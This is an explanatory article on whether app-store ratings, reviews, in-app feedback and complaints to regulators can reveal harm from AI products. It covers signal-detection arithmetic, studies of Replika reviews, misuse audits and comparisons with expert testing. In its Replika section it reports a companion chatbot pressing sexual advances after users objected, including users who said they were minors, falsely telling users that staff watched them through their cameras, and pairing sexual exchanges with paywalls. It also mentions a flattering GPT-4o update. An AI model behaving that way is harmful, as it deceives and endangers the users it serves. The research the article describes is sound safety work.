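# User Ratings and Public Feedback as a Safety Signal for AI Products

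## What ratings, reviews and complaints are, and what a safety signal must do

User feedback on AI products records what people think of chatbots, image generators and similar programs after using them. It takes four main forms. App stores publish a product's star average, which is the mean of its one-to-five ratings, and the text of users' reviews. Users can also give in-app feedback by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a single response, and some people send complaints to public authorities. Developers have used this feedback for years to find bugs and plan features. A newer question is whether it can also reveal harm reliably enough for a buyer to avoid a product, a developer to fix it or a regulator to open an inquiry.

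### Who sees the feedback, and what it is for

An app's star average depends partly on how the store calculates it. Google Play's public average gives extra weight to recent ratings, according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*, though developers can also see the lifetime average. Apple calculates a separate average for each territory and lets developers reset it when they release a new version. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends doing so sparingly. After a reset, the old written reviews stay up, and Apple displays a notice of the reset until the app has enough new ratings. A developer can therefore reset an app's average whether or not they have repaired a dangerous fault.

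Ratings exist to help customers choose apps and to help developers attract customers. Apple advises developers to ask for a rating "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after they finish a level or a task, and allows three such prompts in 365 days. This timing suits a store, but it is close to the worst time to ask about injuries. Apple also accepts ratings only from people who downloaded the app through its store. Someone shown in a faked photograph may never have installed the app that made it, and so couldn't rate it.

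A star rating also combines opinions about every part of an app into one number. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, sorted reviews by subject for apps whose main function is to generate text, images, audio or video. Reviews about the AI itself averaged 4.2 stars, while reviews about everything else, mainly payment and technical faults, averaged 2.8. No one can tell from an app's overall average alone what share of its reviews falls into each group.

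Review text at least gives reasons. Anyone can read it, and the developer can reply in public. Google generally holds new reviews for about 24 hours to check for suspicious activity, but the developer sees them immediately. Both stores also publish short, software-generated summaries of reviews. Google sorts reviews for developers into fixed topics, including privacy, speed, stability and sign-up, but lists no topic for harm. Reviews mostly lack evidence. AlMulla and colleagues found that users report wrong or strange outputs without giving the prompt, the response or a screenshot. In a sample of 96 developer replies, 30% asked for more information and 2% announced a fix.

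In-app feedback, by contrast, provides plenty of evidence but has almost no audience, because a thumbs-down goes to the company along with the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on the entire conversation associated with a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. For its commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it to do research, analyze how well the service works and train models, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that an analyst who finds an alarming exchange cannot easily ask the user what happened next or see a decline over several weeks.

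Complaints to authorities are few and range from trivial to serious. In the United States, many go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in one year, according to Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*. Gizmodo's reporters had to file a freedom-of-information request to see them. Some people could not cancel a subscription. Others had followed the chatbot's instructions and ended up with a sick dog or burned skin, and several described mental health problems. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop, a news outlet on federal technology, that complaints "help target our investigatory resources" and help the agency inform consumers about fraud, but did not say whether it was using them to investigate any AI service. The complaints in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) are free text. One accuses OpenAI of keeping user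 data indefinitely while claiming to delete it, and asks for an investigation. Others are about cryptocurrency services that people had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The size of the record

The public part of this record is very large. AlMulla and colleagues collected 4,312,168 Google Play reviews of 193 generative-AI apps. They dropped reviews that predated an app's AI features, reviews of three words or fewer, and reviews that a language model classed as uninformative. That left 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps, about one in four of the original reviews. *What Users Value and Critique* (Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) covers 292 apps that advertise any kind of AI feature. That team began with 3.9 million reviews and kept 894,000 that mention such a feature. Both teams drew on Google Play, so their collections presumably overlap, and their totals should not be added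 together.

*What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) draws on a smaller, more recent collection of 54,748 reviews of the leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, DeepSeek and Perplexity), gathered in May 2026. Of the 52,080 that passed a first filter for English, 66% had fewer than ten words, and most of those were brief praise. After further cleaning, 17,012 remained. These included 1,841 ChatGPT reviews from a single month, far more than the FTC's 93 complaints in a year.

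The usual estimate, repeated by Chhetri and colleagues, is that about 35% of review content is informative. It comes from *AR-Miner* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2014), for which people labeled sentences from reviews of four Android apps, posted in the winter of 2012–13. The informative share ranged from 24.6% for the game Tap Fish to 55.4% for Facebook, and 35.1% is the mean of the four. None of the apps was a chatbot, but the estimate has held up fairly well. AlMulla and colleagues, using a somewhat broader definition, found 43% of sampled reviews informative before they removed the very short ones.

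The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues defined "informative" as useful to a developer, which covered reports of malfunctions or slow performance and requests for features, fewer advertisements or fewer permissions. They counted pure expressions of emotion as noise. A review saying that an app had left the user frightened, without naming a fault in the software, would very likely fall in the discarded 65%. Later studies had other aims. *User-centric AI* (Alabduljabbar, 2024) used 11,549 reviews of five AI apps to judge usability. Hossain and colleagues coded a sample of their reviews for twelve themes, which include pricing, privacy and sign-in problems but not injury.

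The standard methods also favour common topics. Chen and colleagues rank groups of similar reviews partly by size, because a small group may reflect a few users' own mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recognise a topic only when at least 30 similar reviews form a cluster, and the most negative topics they found were advertisements, sign-in, server errors and price. AlMulla and colleagues left the Health & Fitness category out of their topic analysis because its 729 informative reviews were too few to yield distinct topics. These choices are sensible for deciding which bug to fix first, but they can rank low or exclude the reviews needed to find a rare and serious harm.

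### What a safety signal must do

A safety signal is information suggesting that a product is causing harm. It must be strong enough to justify an investigation, but it need not prove the harm. A single detailed, credible account may qualify, but one-star reviews about the subscription price do not, even if there are ten thousand of them.

Two measures describe how well a method picks out such information. Recall is the share of real cases that the method finds, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. If TP is the number of real cases flagged, FN the number of real cases missed and FP the number of false alarms, then

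recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real cases in the material being searched. The base rate made the task easy for Chen and colleagues' filter, since a quarter to a half of the sentences were of the kind they wanted. Reports of serious harm are far rarer, so a high accuracy score means little when looking for them. If one review in a thousand reports harm, a program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

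How much precision a safety signal needs depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. A developer who can check the conversation log in a minute can tolerate many more false alarms than a regulator who must open a formal inquiry. The signal must also be timely, so that somebody able to stop a harm learns of it soon after it starts.

Users can report only the problems they notice, and no software can raise recall above that limit. Economists classify goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods from experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives the standard examples of clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the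 buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Darby and Karni's typical example was the repair service, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). The car runs again, but the owner does not know whether it needed the new part.

Classifying attributes is more useful here than classifying goods, because one AI product has all three kinds. The monthly price of a chatbot is a search attribute. Whether it replies in the language of the question is an experience attribute, and some DeepSeek reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' collection had asked in English and received replies in Chinese. Whether the company erases a conversation when the user presses "delete" is a credence attribute, because the user may suspect that it doesn't, as the person who complained to the FTC did, but cannot check.

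The boundary between credence and experience attributes can shift. Most people cannot judge whether a chatbot's household advice is sound, but they can tell it was bad if following it burns their skin. An injury that follows quickly and has an obvious cause turns a credence attribute into an experience attribute.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an app has a million users and seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. One user in a hundred writes a review, so there are about 10,000 reviews. If harmed users are no more likely to write than anyone else, about one of those reviews comes from them. If they are ten times as likely to write, and all who do so recognise and describe the harm, there are about ten such reviews, a base rate of roughly one in a thousand.

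Now let a classifier, a program that sorts reviews into those that report harm and those that do not, go through the whole set. It has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a hundred of the harmless reviews. It flags nine of the ten real reports and about 100 others:

precision = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the flagged reviews to be real. If harmed users had been no more likely to write reviews than other users, precision would have been below 1%.

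A precision of 8% is low but still useful. A flagged review has about a one in twelve chance of reporting real harm, compared with one in a thousand for reviews overall, and one person can read all 109 flagged reviews in an afternoon. Someone has to read them, because the number of flags hardly distinguishes the dangerous product from a safe one. A harmless app with as many reviews would produce about 100 flags, give or take ten by chance. The star average is even less informative. If the app otherwise averages 4.5 stars and all ten harmed reviewers give it one star, the average falls by less than four thousandths of a star.

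The 90% recall applies only to reviews. Of the 100 people the app harmed, 90 wrote nothing and the classifier missed one of the other ten, so the recall of the whole process is 9%. If the harm occurs evenly over a year, the nine true reports arrive at a rate of less than one a month, so even a developer who reads every flagged review the same day may wait weeks for the first real one. These figures all depend on the factor of ten, which is a guess about selection bias, the error that arises because people who give feedback differ from those who do not.

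### Three views

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do with feedback. Some think public reviews expose harms that testing missed, because people use products in ways no tester thought of. Others think ratings measure satisfaction, and that judging safety takes expert testing. Still others think feedback works only in a structured reporting system, where people report harm in a set format to a body that can follow up. They disagree largely over factual questions: who gives feedback, which harms users can see, whether users reward behaviour that harms them, how many reviews are fake, and what changes once AI can write the reviews.

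## The case that public reviews reveal harms that testing missed

People who expect public reviews to expose hidden harms point first to the number of users. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A team that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 300,000 for a 95% chance. A million users, each having one conversation a day, will encounter it about ten times a day. If one in a hundred of the people affected writes about it publicly, a report will appear about every ten days.

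Users bring situations to a product that a tester may not think of, such as a child who has lied about her age or a parent who secretly installs a tracking app on a teenager's phone. A developer can set one program to hold 300,000 conversations with another, but somebody still has to think of what those conversations should contain. Anyone who has downloaded an app can also describe in public what it did without the developer's consent, which an outside researcher needs to read conversation logs. Public complaints sometimes change a product quickly, as in 2025, when complaints about flattery helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

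If this view is right, users of some products should have described harms in their reviews before journalists, researchers or regulators warned of them. The best-documented AI case is the companion app Replika.

### What Replika's reviewers reported

The American company Luka markets Replika as "a companion who cares" and lists it under Health & Fitness, the category that AlMulla and colleagues left out of their topic analysis. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on the American Google Play store between September 2017 and October 2023. They were looking for complaints of unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot.

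The researchers first dropped 51,730 reviews that were shorter than six tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 68, excluding the long ones to save money on the language model that would later sort the reviews. A sentiment program then picked out 35,105 negative reviews. Two people independently labelled 500 reviews as harassment complaints or not, and agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.994. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo a definition of online sexual harassment and the same 500 reviews, and its labels matched the human ones fairly well, at 0.799 on a related measure. GPT-4 reached 0.837 but cost too much. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 1,040 of the 35,105 reviews, and human readers removed 240 false alarms, leaving 800.

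The model's precision was therefore 77%. Its recall over the whole set is unknown because nobody checked the roughly 34,000 reviews it didn't flag. The earlier filters also discarded the longest and probably most detailed accounts, along with any complaints in reviews that the sentiment program classified as positive. The true number of complaints is probably higher than 800.

The researchers sorted the complaints by type of incident, and one review could belong to several categories. The largest group, 317 reviews, gave too little detail to classify. In 177, the chatbot kept making sexual advances after the user had objected. In 106, it sent unsolicited sexual pictures or requested photographs of the user. Ninety-three reviewers described what looked to them like a sales technique, in which the chatbot began a romantic or sexual exchange and the app then offered a paid subscription to continue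 it. Seventy-nine complained about how early the advances came, in one case at the seventh message. Twenty-three described role-play that turned sexual or disturbing.

The 85 reviews about failed safety measures matter most to the argument for public feedback. These users had pressed thumbs-down, told the chatbot to stop, or chosen a relationship setting such as friend or mentor, but the advances continued, even for some who had paid for a sibling setting. Their in-app feedback went to Luka and, as far as they could tell, changed nothing. Posting a public review let people outside the company read the complaint.

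Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, including one who said they were in elementary school. They expressed disgust more often than fear. Another review described sexual role-play that continued after the user told the chatbot they were underage. Concerns about privacy or children using the app appear in 111 reviews.

Nobody could check these accounts against the conversations. Google Play reviews don't include the writer's age or gender, so the 21 may include adults, and some of the other reviewers may have been children. A few reviews contain claims that are probably false. Several people believed that Luka's staff were watching them through their phone cameras, because the chatbot had told them so, and others thought that human employees were typing the replies. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute the camera claims to the chatbot making things up. Even if those claims are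 false, the reviews that make them are fairly good evidence that the chatbot was frightening people.

### What the star average would have shown

The 800 complaints make up 0.52% of the 154,315 reviews. Suppose that all 800 reviewers gave one star and that the remaining reviews averaged 4.5, a figure assumed only for this calculation. The complaints would then lower the star average by

(800 / 154,315) × (4.5 − 1) ≈ 0.018

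or about 0.02 of a star. Rounded to one decimal place, the app would show 4.5 with or without them. In the worst month, 2.97% of reviews were harassment complaints, and on the same assumptions that month's average would have dropped by 0.1, a change with many innocent explanations. Review text can carry a warning that the average hides, and here it did so for years.

### Whether Replika's reviewers were first

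Complaints of sexual harassment appeared on Google Play from the app's release in 2017 onward. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars gained the ability to send selfies, and the worst month was probably December 2022. (Namvarpour and colleagues give December 2023, but their data end in October 2023, and they place the peak just before the press took notice.)

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), begins with journalists' detailed reports of their own tests of Replika. It then gives the authority's findings that sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that nothing blocked a user who openly declared being under age. After these findings, it notes that "several reviews" in the two main app stores complained of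 sexually inappropriate content. Luka later restricted erotic role-play, and the complaints fell sharply. The authority eventually fined Luka €5 million, according to Garante privacy's *AI*.

The reviewers reported the problem first, by several months counting from the surge or by years counting from the earliest complaints. But the press tests seem to have prompted the regulator to act, with the reviews as corroboration. The claim that testing had missed the harm is also weakened, because journalists found the problem once they tested the app. This suggests that competent testers outside Luka could have found it earlier if any had been looking. A sexual message followed by a subscription offer also looks more like a sales feature than a fault that Luka's own testers overlooked. Outsiders may therefore have learned much more from the reviews than Luka did.

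### Searching without knowing the harm

Namvarpour and colleagues could write a definition for their classifier because the press had already described the problem. A developer looking for new harms in reviews has no such description to work from, and researchers have mostly studied other concerns. In *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, Sorathiya and Ginde (2026) surveyed 37 studies published since 2012 and found that many concentrate on privacy and security, while safety, meaning physical or psychological harm to users, gets much less attention.

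One way around this difficulty is to search for the language of complaint in general. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, Massenon, Gambo and colleagues did this to find reports of hallucinations, which are false or nonsensical statements that a language model makes with apparent confidence. They gathered 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. About 350,000 contained a word such as "chatbot" or "generated", and about 20,000 of those also contained a phrase such as "made up" or "makes no sense". An algorithm ranked a review higher if one sentence mentioned both the AI and an error, if its vocabulary resembled that of other complaints about false output, or if its tone was strongly negative. A low star rating added to the score only when the text already suggested a hallucination. Two researchers then read 1,000 reviews from the top of the list and confirmed 350 reports of hallucination.

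Massenon and colleagues confirmed 350 reports of hallucinations in the 1,000 reviews they read, and from this they estimate that 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews report hallucinations. That estimate is only a minimum, because it divides 350 by 20,000 and nobody read the other 19,000. The stated accuracy is also hard to interpret. They give a precision of 65% and a recall of 78%, but 350 confirmed reports in 1,000 reviews is a precision of 35%. The higher figure may apply to a stricter cut-off within the 1,000. The recall covers only the 1,000 reviews they read, so the share of hallucination complaints that the method found across all 3 million reviews is unknown.

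Users mostly complained about plain errors. Wrong facts, such as a travel guide naming Paris as the capital of England, made up 38% of the confirmed reports. Nonsense or irrelevant answers made up 25%, and invented details 15%. These figures include only the errors that users caught. The reports averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI features without reporting a hallucination, so in this case individual reviewers' ratings did reflect the errors. However, few of the examples amount to harm. With this method, a team can cut 3 million reviews down to a set small enough for two people to read. About one in three reviews in that set is worth reading, but the set may not include the serious cases.

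### How a misuse audit works

*Understanding Mobile App Reviews to Guide Misuse Audits*, published in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, presents a more complete method for finding apps that people use to spy on or stalk others. An ordinary audit of an app's source code tends to miss these apps because the code may do just what its developer intended. For example, Find My iPhone works correctly when it locates a phone, but a parent or partner can cause harm by forcing someone to be locatable.

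The researchers started with an earlier team's list of 2,707 iPhone apps that could be used to spy on a partner. Of these, 1,687 had reviews, 11.57 million in all. To see whether the reviews contained anything useful, the researchers searched them for "spy", "stalk" and "stealth", found 5,287 matching reviews, and read a random 1,000 of those. They judged that 403 of the 1,000 described misuse or the potential for it.

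These reviews came from victims, worried third parties and abusers. The abusers were often delighted with the product and could give it five stars, so a search limited to negative reviews, as in the Replika study, would have missed their reviews. Abusers' boasts also help make up for the missing reviews of victims who never installed the app and so cannot rate it.

The next step was to teach a program to rank reviews by how much they deserved attention. Two of the researchers rated 1,884 reviews, about half of them with the three search words and half without, on two scales from 1 to 4. Convincingness was how firmly and specifically the review described misuse, and severity was how badly it affected the victim. They combined the two into a single score:

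alarmingness = √(convincingness × severity)

This is the geometric mean, which favours reviews that do reasonably well on both scales. A review rated 4 for one quality and 1 for the other gets 2, compared with 2.5 under an ordinary average. A review rated 3 for both qualities gets 3.

To apply this to all 11.57 million reviews, the researchers used software that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a second program to predict the two ratings from those numbers. They left out star ratings, which were misleading because abusers who were satisfied with an app rated it highly. A statistical procedure then used the predicted ratings for each app's reviews to rank the apps. This method flagged 100 of the original apps and another 90 among 788 similar apps that Apple's store had recommended alongside them.

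Recall in this second group was 71.6%. The researchers preferred high recall to high precision because a false alarm wastes an audit, while a miss leaves victims exposed. However, they determined which apps were truly open to misuse by reading reviews, so the 71.6% leaves out any app whose victims and abusers did not describe the misuse in a review.

Human readers made the final decision, confirming 156 apps after reading each candidate's 50 most alarming reviews and then the reviews with the search words. They also installed one of the apps, SaferKid Text Monitoring, on two phones and verified that the parent's phone displayed the child's messages, calls and browsing history. The best way to use a review as a safety signal is probably to decide from it where to look, and then test what the app can do.

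The method did badly where misuse was rare. It flagged one of 100 popular utility apps, and that was a false alarm. Its results held up better over time. The researchers collected reviews posted since January 2020 for 50 of the confirmed apps, and 47 still had reviews that described misuse.

The complaints were already old when the researchers mined them, and one of the alarming reviews of Find My iPhone dates from 2014. The researchers reported all the confirmed apps to Apple and found that 17 had already left the store, for unknown reasons. Only 90 of the developers offered a way to contact them, and 14 replied. Of those who replied, six acknowledged the misuse or pointed to the work of their privacy teams, and five assumed that their users would never misuse the app.

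### What the app stores did with the warnings

In 2019 Reed Albergotti and Al Johri of The Washington Post used a machine-learning program to search more than 130,000 App Store reviews of six apps that connect strangers by video or chat. They then read by hand the more than 1,500 reviews that mentioned uncomfortable sexual situations. MacDailyNews' *Report claims 1,500 instances of unwanted sexual behavior on six apps* (2019) summarised their findings. According to the full article, reprinted as Daily Herald's *Apple says its App Store is 'a safe and trusted place'*, such reports made up about 2% of the reviews of Monkey, which Apple had approved for users aged 12 and over, and at least 19% of the reviews of ChatLive. On the assumptions used above for Replika, ChatLive's share would lower a star average by about 0.7, so the average hides only harms that few reviewers report.

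Some of these reviewers had found problems that a tester would have struggled to discover. Monkey let users flag one another for indecent behaviour, as Apple's rules required, and put flagged users in a separate pool where they could meet only each other. Many reviewers complained that strangers had flagged them for no good reason, and that they then met almost nobody but men performing sexual acts. A reporting feature meant to protect young users had put some of them in greater danger, and a tester working alone would have noticed this only after being wrongly put in that pool.

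These reviews appeared long before any action was taken. One young woman had warned about Chat for Strangers more than five years earlier. A mother in New Orleans reviewed Yubo hoping Apple would see it, and heard nothing. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran Apple's app review until 2016, told the Post that Apple did not read user reviews for signs of rule-breaking and that ideally a bot would do so. After the reporters' inquiries, Monkey's age rating rose to 17.

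Brian Levine of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley built something similar to that bot. Their App Danger Project is a public website that searches app reviews for signs of danger to children. UMass Amherst announced it in *Levine and Farid Launch New Website to Increase Safety of Children Online* (2022). According to New York Times results relayed in PhoneArena's *Free website looks at user reviews*, a fifth of 550 social networking apps had at least two reviews complaining of child sexual abuse material, and 81 had seven or more. For one of the apps, Hoop, 176 of about 32,000 reviews since 2019 mentioned sexual abuse. That share, 0.55%, is close to Replika's and would be as hard to see in an average rating.

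Outside evidence supported the warnings in these reviews. In more than a dozen criminal cases, the US Justice Department described Hoop and two other apps as tools for soliciting sexual images from children or arranging to meet them. Prosecutors therefore already knew about individual crimes on those apps, and the project contributed a way for parents to find the warnings before installing an app.

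Google investigated the listed apps and found no abuse material. Its spokesman accepted that reviews can trigger an investigation but said that "allegations from reviews are not reliable enough on their own". Hall reports in *Apple removed 10 apps from App Store after being flagged* that Apple removed ten apps and declined to name them or give reasons. The site listed 146 apps from Apple's store at the time, so Apple removed about 7% of them. That share doesn't measure the list's precision, because an app can be dangerous to children without breaking Apple's rules.

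Hall's account also shows that an app without worrying reviews can still be unsafe. A search on the site returned 23 worrying reviews for Snapchat, four for Facebook and none for Instagram. Yet The New York Times later found adult men, including paedophiles, among the followers of Instagram accounts that parents ran for their young daughters.

The newspaper mentioned that earlier finding in a December 2024 article about the sexual abuse of children on livestreaming apps, republished by The Salt Lake Tribune as *On these apps, the dark promise of mothers sexually abusing children* (2024). Reporters learned of the livestreamed abuse from a man who had paid to watch it and had then passed recordings to a child-protection centre. They then found more than 80 apps that advertised children. Reviews of four apps mentioned parents exploiting their children, according to an analysis by the reporters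 and Levine. These reviews described the danger directly, but the discovery still came from the man's tip. It is unclear when the reviews first appeared, but Homeland Security Investigations, the main US agency for such crimes, had not been focusing on the apps.

Apple told the newspaper that its standard process had already caught most of the apps the reporters identified, and it took down 20 more. Google again "did not immediately uncover" abuse material but suspended the apps as a precaution. This is weak evidence that the reviewers were wrong, because an undercover agent explained that the evidence often disappears when a livestream ends. Representatives of two of the apps, Gaze and Tango, suggested that competitors might have written the reviews, and a store that acts on review text alone cannot quickly rule that out.

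### The restaurant precedent

In most of these cases, there is no independent inspection to compare the reviews with. Restaurants are an exception, because health departments inspect them and publish the scores. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang et al., 2013) trained a program to recognise dirty restaurants in Seattle from their Yelp reviews. The program distinguished severe offenders from restaurants with no violations with over 82% accuracy. This result became a leading argument for using public reviews to decide where to send inspectors.

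In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) repeated Kang and colleagues' analysis and found that the result depended on the choice of data. Kang and colleagues had cut about 13,000 inspections down to 612 with extreme scores. This removed the middling restaurants, which are the hardest to classify, and made severe offenders far more common in the sample than in the city, where a health department has to choose among all restaurants. When Altenburger and Ho used the full set of inspections and predicted the actual scores, the reviews did worse than a restaurant's own inspection history. Adding the reviews to that history and other existing information did not significantly improve the predictions.

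Seattle's restaurant reviews added little because the city already had years of inspection records. No regulator holds similar records for most companion apps and chatbots, so reviews could add much more there. The lack of records also means that nobody has yet been able to test reviews of AI products the way the restaurant reviews were tested.

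## The case that ratings measure satisfaction and safety needs expert testing

People who want experts to test AI products argue that a star rating measures how much a user liked a product. To learn whether it is safe, they say, someone has to know what could go wrong, create the conditions in which it would, and compare the result with a standard. A user who enjoys a chatbot's company may give it five stars without ever having mentioned suicide to it, so the rating doesn't show how the chatbot would respond. Restaurant inspectors similarly check things that diners rarely see, such as how cold a kitchen keeps its meat.

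The main evidence for this view comes from studies that compare users' ratings with experts' scores for the same products. If user satisfaction were a good indicator of safety, the two would largely agree.

### Ratings and laboratory tests

The best-known comparison concerns ordinary goods. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared the Amazon star averages of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products in laboratories. The averages combined 344,157 ratings, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. Several categories matter for safety, such as car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors.

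The product with the higher average star rating did better in objective tests only 57% of the time, de Langhe says in CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. A coin toss would pick the better of two products 50% of the time. Even when two averages differed by more than one star, Consumer Reports favoured the higher-rated product only about two-thirds of the time, The Conversation reports.

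Part of the mismatch arose because expensive products and premium brands had higher star averages than their test scores warranted. The averages also failed to predict resale prices, a check that doesn't depend on Consumer Reports having measured the right things. De Langhe's explanation is that judging performance means comparing products side by side, under the same conditions and with instruments, and "you can't assume that people follow such a scientific approach". For example, parents can tell whether a car seat is easy to fit, but few have seen how well theirs protects a child in a crash.

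Two published replies disputed how much this matters. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, find the low correlation unsurprising, partly because of unresolved statistical issues and partly because consumers differ, including in how they use ratings. They add that buyers consult several sources and decide more efficiently when those sources are uncorrelated. Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, calls the conclusions overstated and argues that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality and that only a small minority of consumers use Consumer Reports.

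Winer and Fader's point about several sources helps someone buying a car seat, who can learn about comfort from reviews and about crash protection from laboratory tests, but it does not help anyone who wants to use star ratings as a safety signal. If star averages and test scores both tracked safety, even imperfectly, they would be fairly well correlated. Because they are only weakly correlated, at least one of them must be a poor measure of safety. The weak correlation seems to be a reliable finding, since *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) replicated it.

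### Ratings and expert scores for health apps

Comparing user ratings with expert testing gives much the same result for health apps as for smoke alarms. *Don’t judge a book or health app by its cover* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2024) used assessments of 881 Android health apps by ORCHA, a British company that specialises in such work. At least two trained reviewers answered about 300 mostly yes-or-no questions on each app, and a third settled disputes. ORCHA scored each app from 0 to 100 for user experience, data privacy, and professional and clinical assurance, which is roughly the quality of its medical backing.

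Hyzy and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between these scores and the apps' star averages. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items. With n apps, and d standing for the difference between an app's two positions,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was −0.024 for ORCHA's overall score, −0.043 for clinical assurance and −0.020 for privacy, none of them distinguishable from chance.

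The correlation for user experience was only 0.010, which complicates the usual interpretation. Users may be unable to judge an app's privacy or medical content, but they can judge whether it is pleasant to use. So ORCHA's reviewers and the public probably meant different things by a good user experience, and the same may be true of the other scores.

Most of the star averages were also close together, which limits what any correlation could show here. Of the 881 apps, 608 had four stars or more. Two apps drawn at random would both come from that group 48% of the time, and their order might depend on a tenth of a star. A price rise or a bad update could easily reverse that order. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if two-star apps were usually worse than four-star ones. The low-rated apps offer little support for that possibility, though there are few of them. The 51 apps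 below three stars had a median overall score of about 59, compared with 60 for the 608 with four or more.

Levine, Co and colleagues (2020) did find a modest link in an earlier study, *Design and testing of a mobile health application rating tool*. They developed a 27-item scoring tool and applied it to 211 apps for chronic disease. Among the 154 apps with star ratings, the rank correlation between stars and tool scores was 0.24. They had deliberately chosen apps from both sides of the four-star line, so the star averages were more spread out than in Hyzy and colleagues' sample. The tool also partly measured satisfaction, because it asked raters how attractive each app was and how many stars they would give it. Even so, apps with four stars or more averaged 3.04 out of 5 on the tool, against 2.89 for the rest, and that gap could be due to chance.

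De Chantal, Chagnon and colleagues (2022) compared user and expert ratings for 1,233 app listings in *Evidence of User-Expert Gaps in Health App Ratings and Implications for Practice*. They found correlations between −0.12 and 0.14, depending on the store and the number of reviews. They also report that about 80% of listings had similar user and expert ratings, but their definition of "similar" is loose. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and both followed a bell curve, about 75% of apps would still count as similar.

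Individual apps show more clearly that ratings can mislead. Instant Blood Pressure, one of de Chantal and colleagues' examples, had very favourable ratings until researchers discovered that its readings were inaccurate, and it left the market soon afterwards. Its users had no second instrument to compare it with. Ratings can also be too low. Dexcom G6, the app for a glucose monitor, averaged 2.38 stars on Android, although experts placed it far above the typical app.

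Both ORCHA and Therappx, the Canadian company that supplied de Chantal and colleagues' expert scores, assess apps as a business and employ some of the researchers, so they have an interest in finding that star ratings are not enough. More importantly, none of these studies counted people harmed by an app. An app with poor data protection gets a low score whether or not it has harmed anyone. The studies therefore provide good evidence that star ratings do not match experts' opinions of quality, but weaker evidence about harm.

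### Preference and safety in AI models

These samples also predate current AI apps. ORCHA published the last of its assessments in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Two smaller comparisons from 2025, *Cognitive Training Mobile Apps for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment* and *Evaluation of Mobile Intermittent Fasting Applications in Chinese App Stores*, again found no significant correlation between store ratings and expert scores, but neither covers chatbots. Nobody seems to have compared average star ratings with expert safety scores for generative-AI apps.

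The nearest test concerns the models inside such apps. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 judgments by more than 736 clinicians, who compared 13 models. For each judgment, a clinician read two answers to a medical question, without knowing which model had written which, and chose the better one. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant the answer was misleading or unsafe.

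OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B won the most favour and also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0%. Llama 3.3 came second from last in preference with a failure rate of 6.8%. For the 12 models with listed failure rates, one can rank them by preference and again by safety and put both orders into the formula above. The squared differences add up to 267.5, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 267.5) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.06

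or almost no relationship. (A chart in the paper gives −0.64, which the listed failure rates do not reproduce.) The models did not all face the same questions, and those that could read images received more of the hard cases, so this is not a fair ranking of which model is most dangerous.

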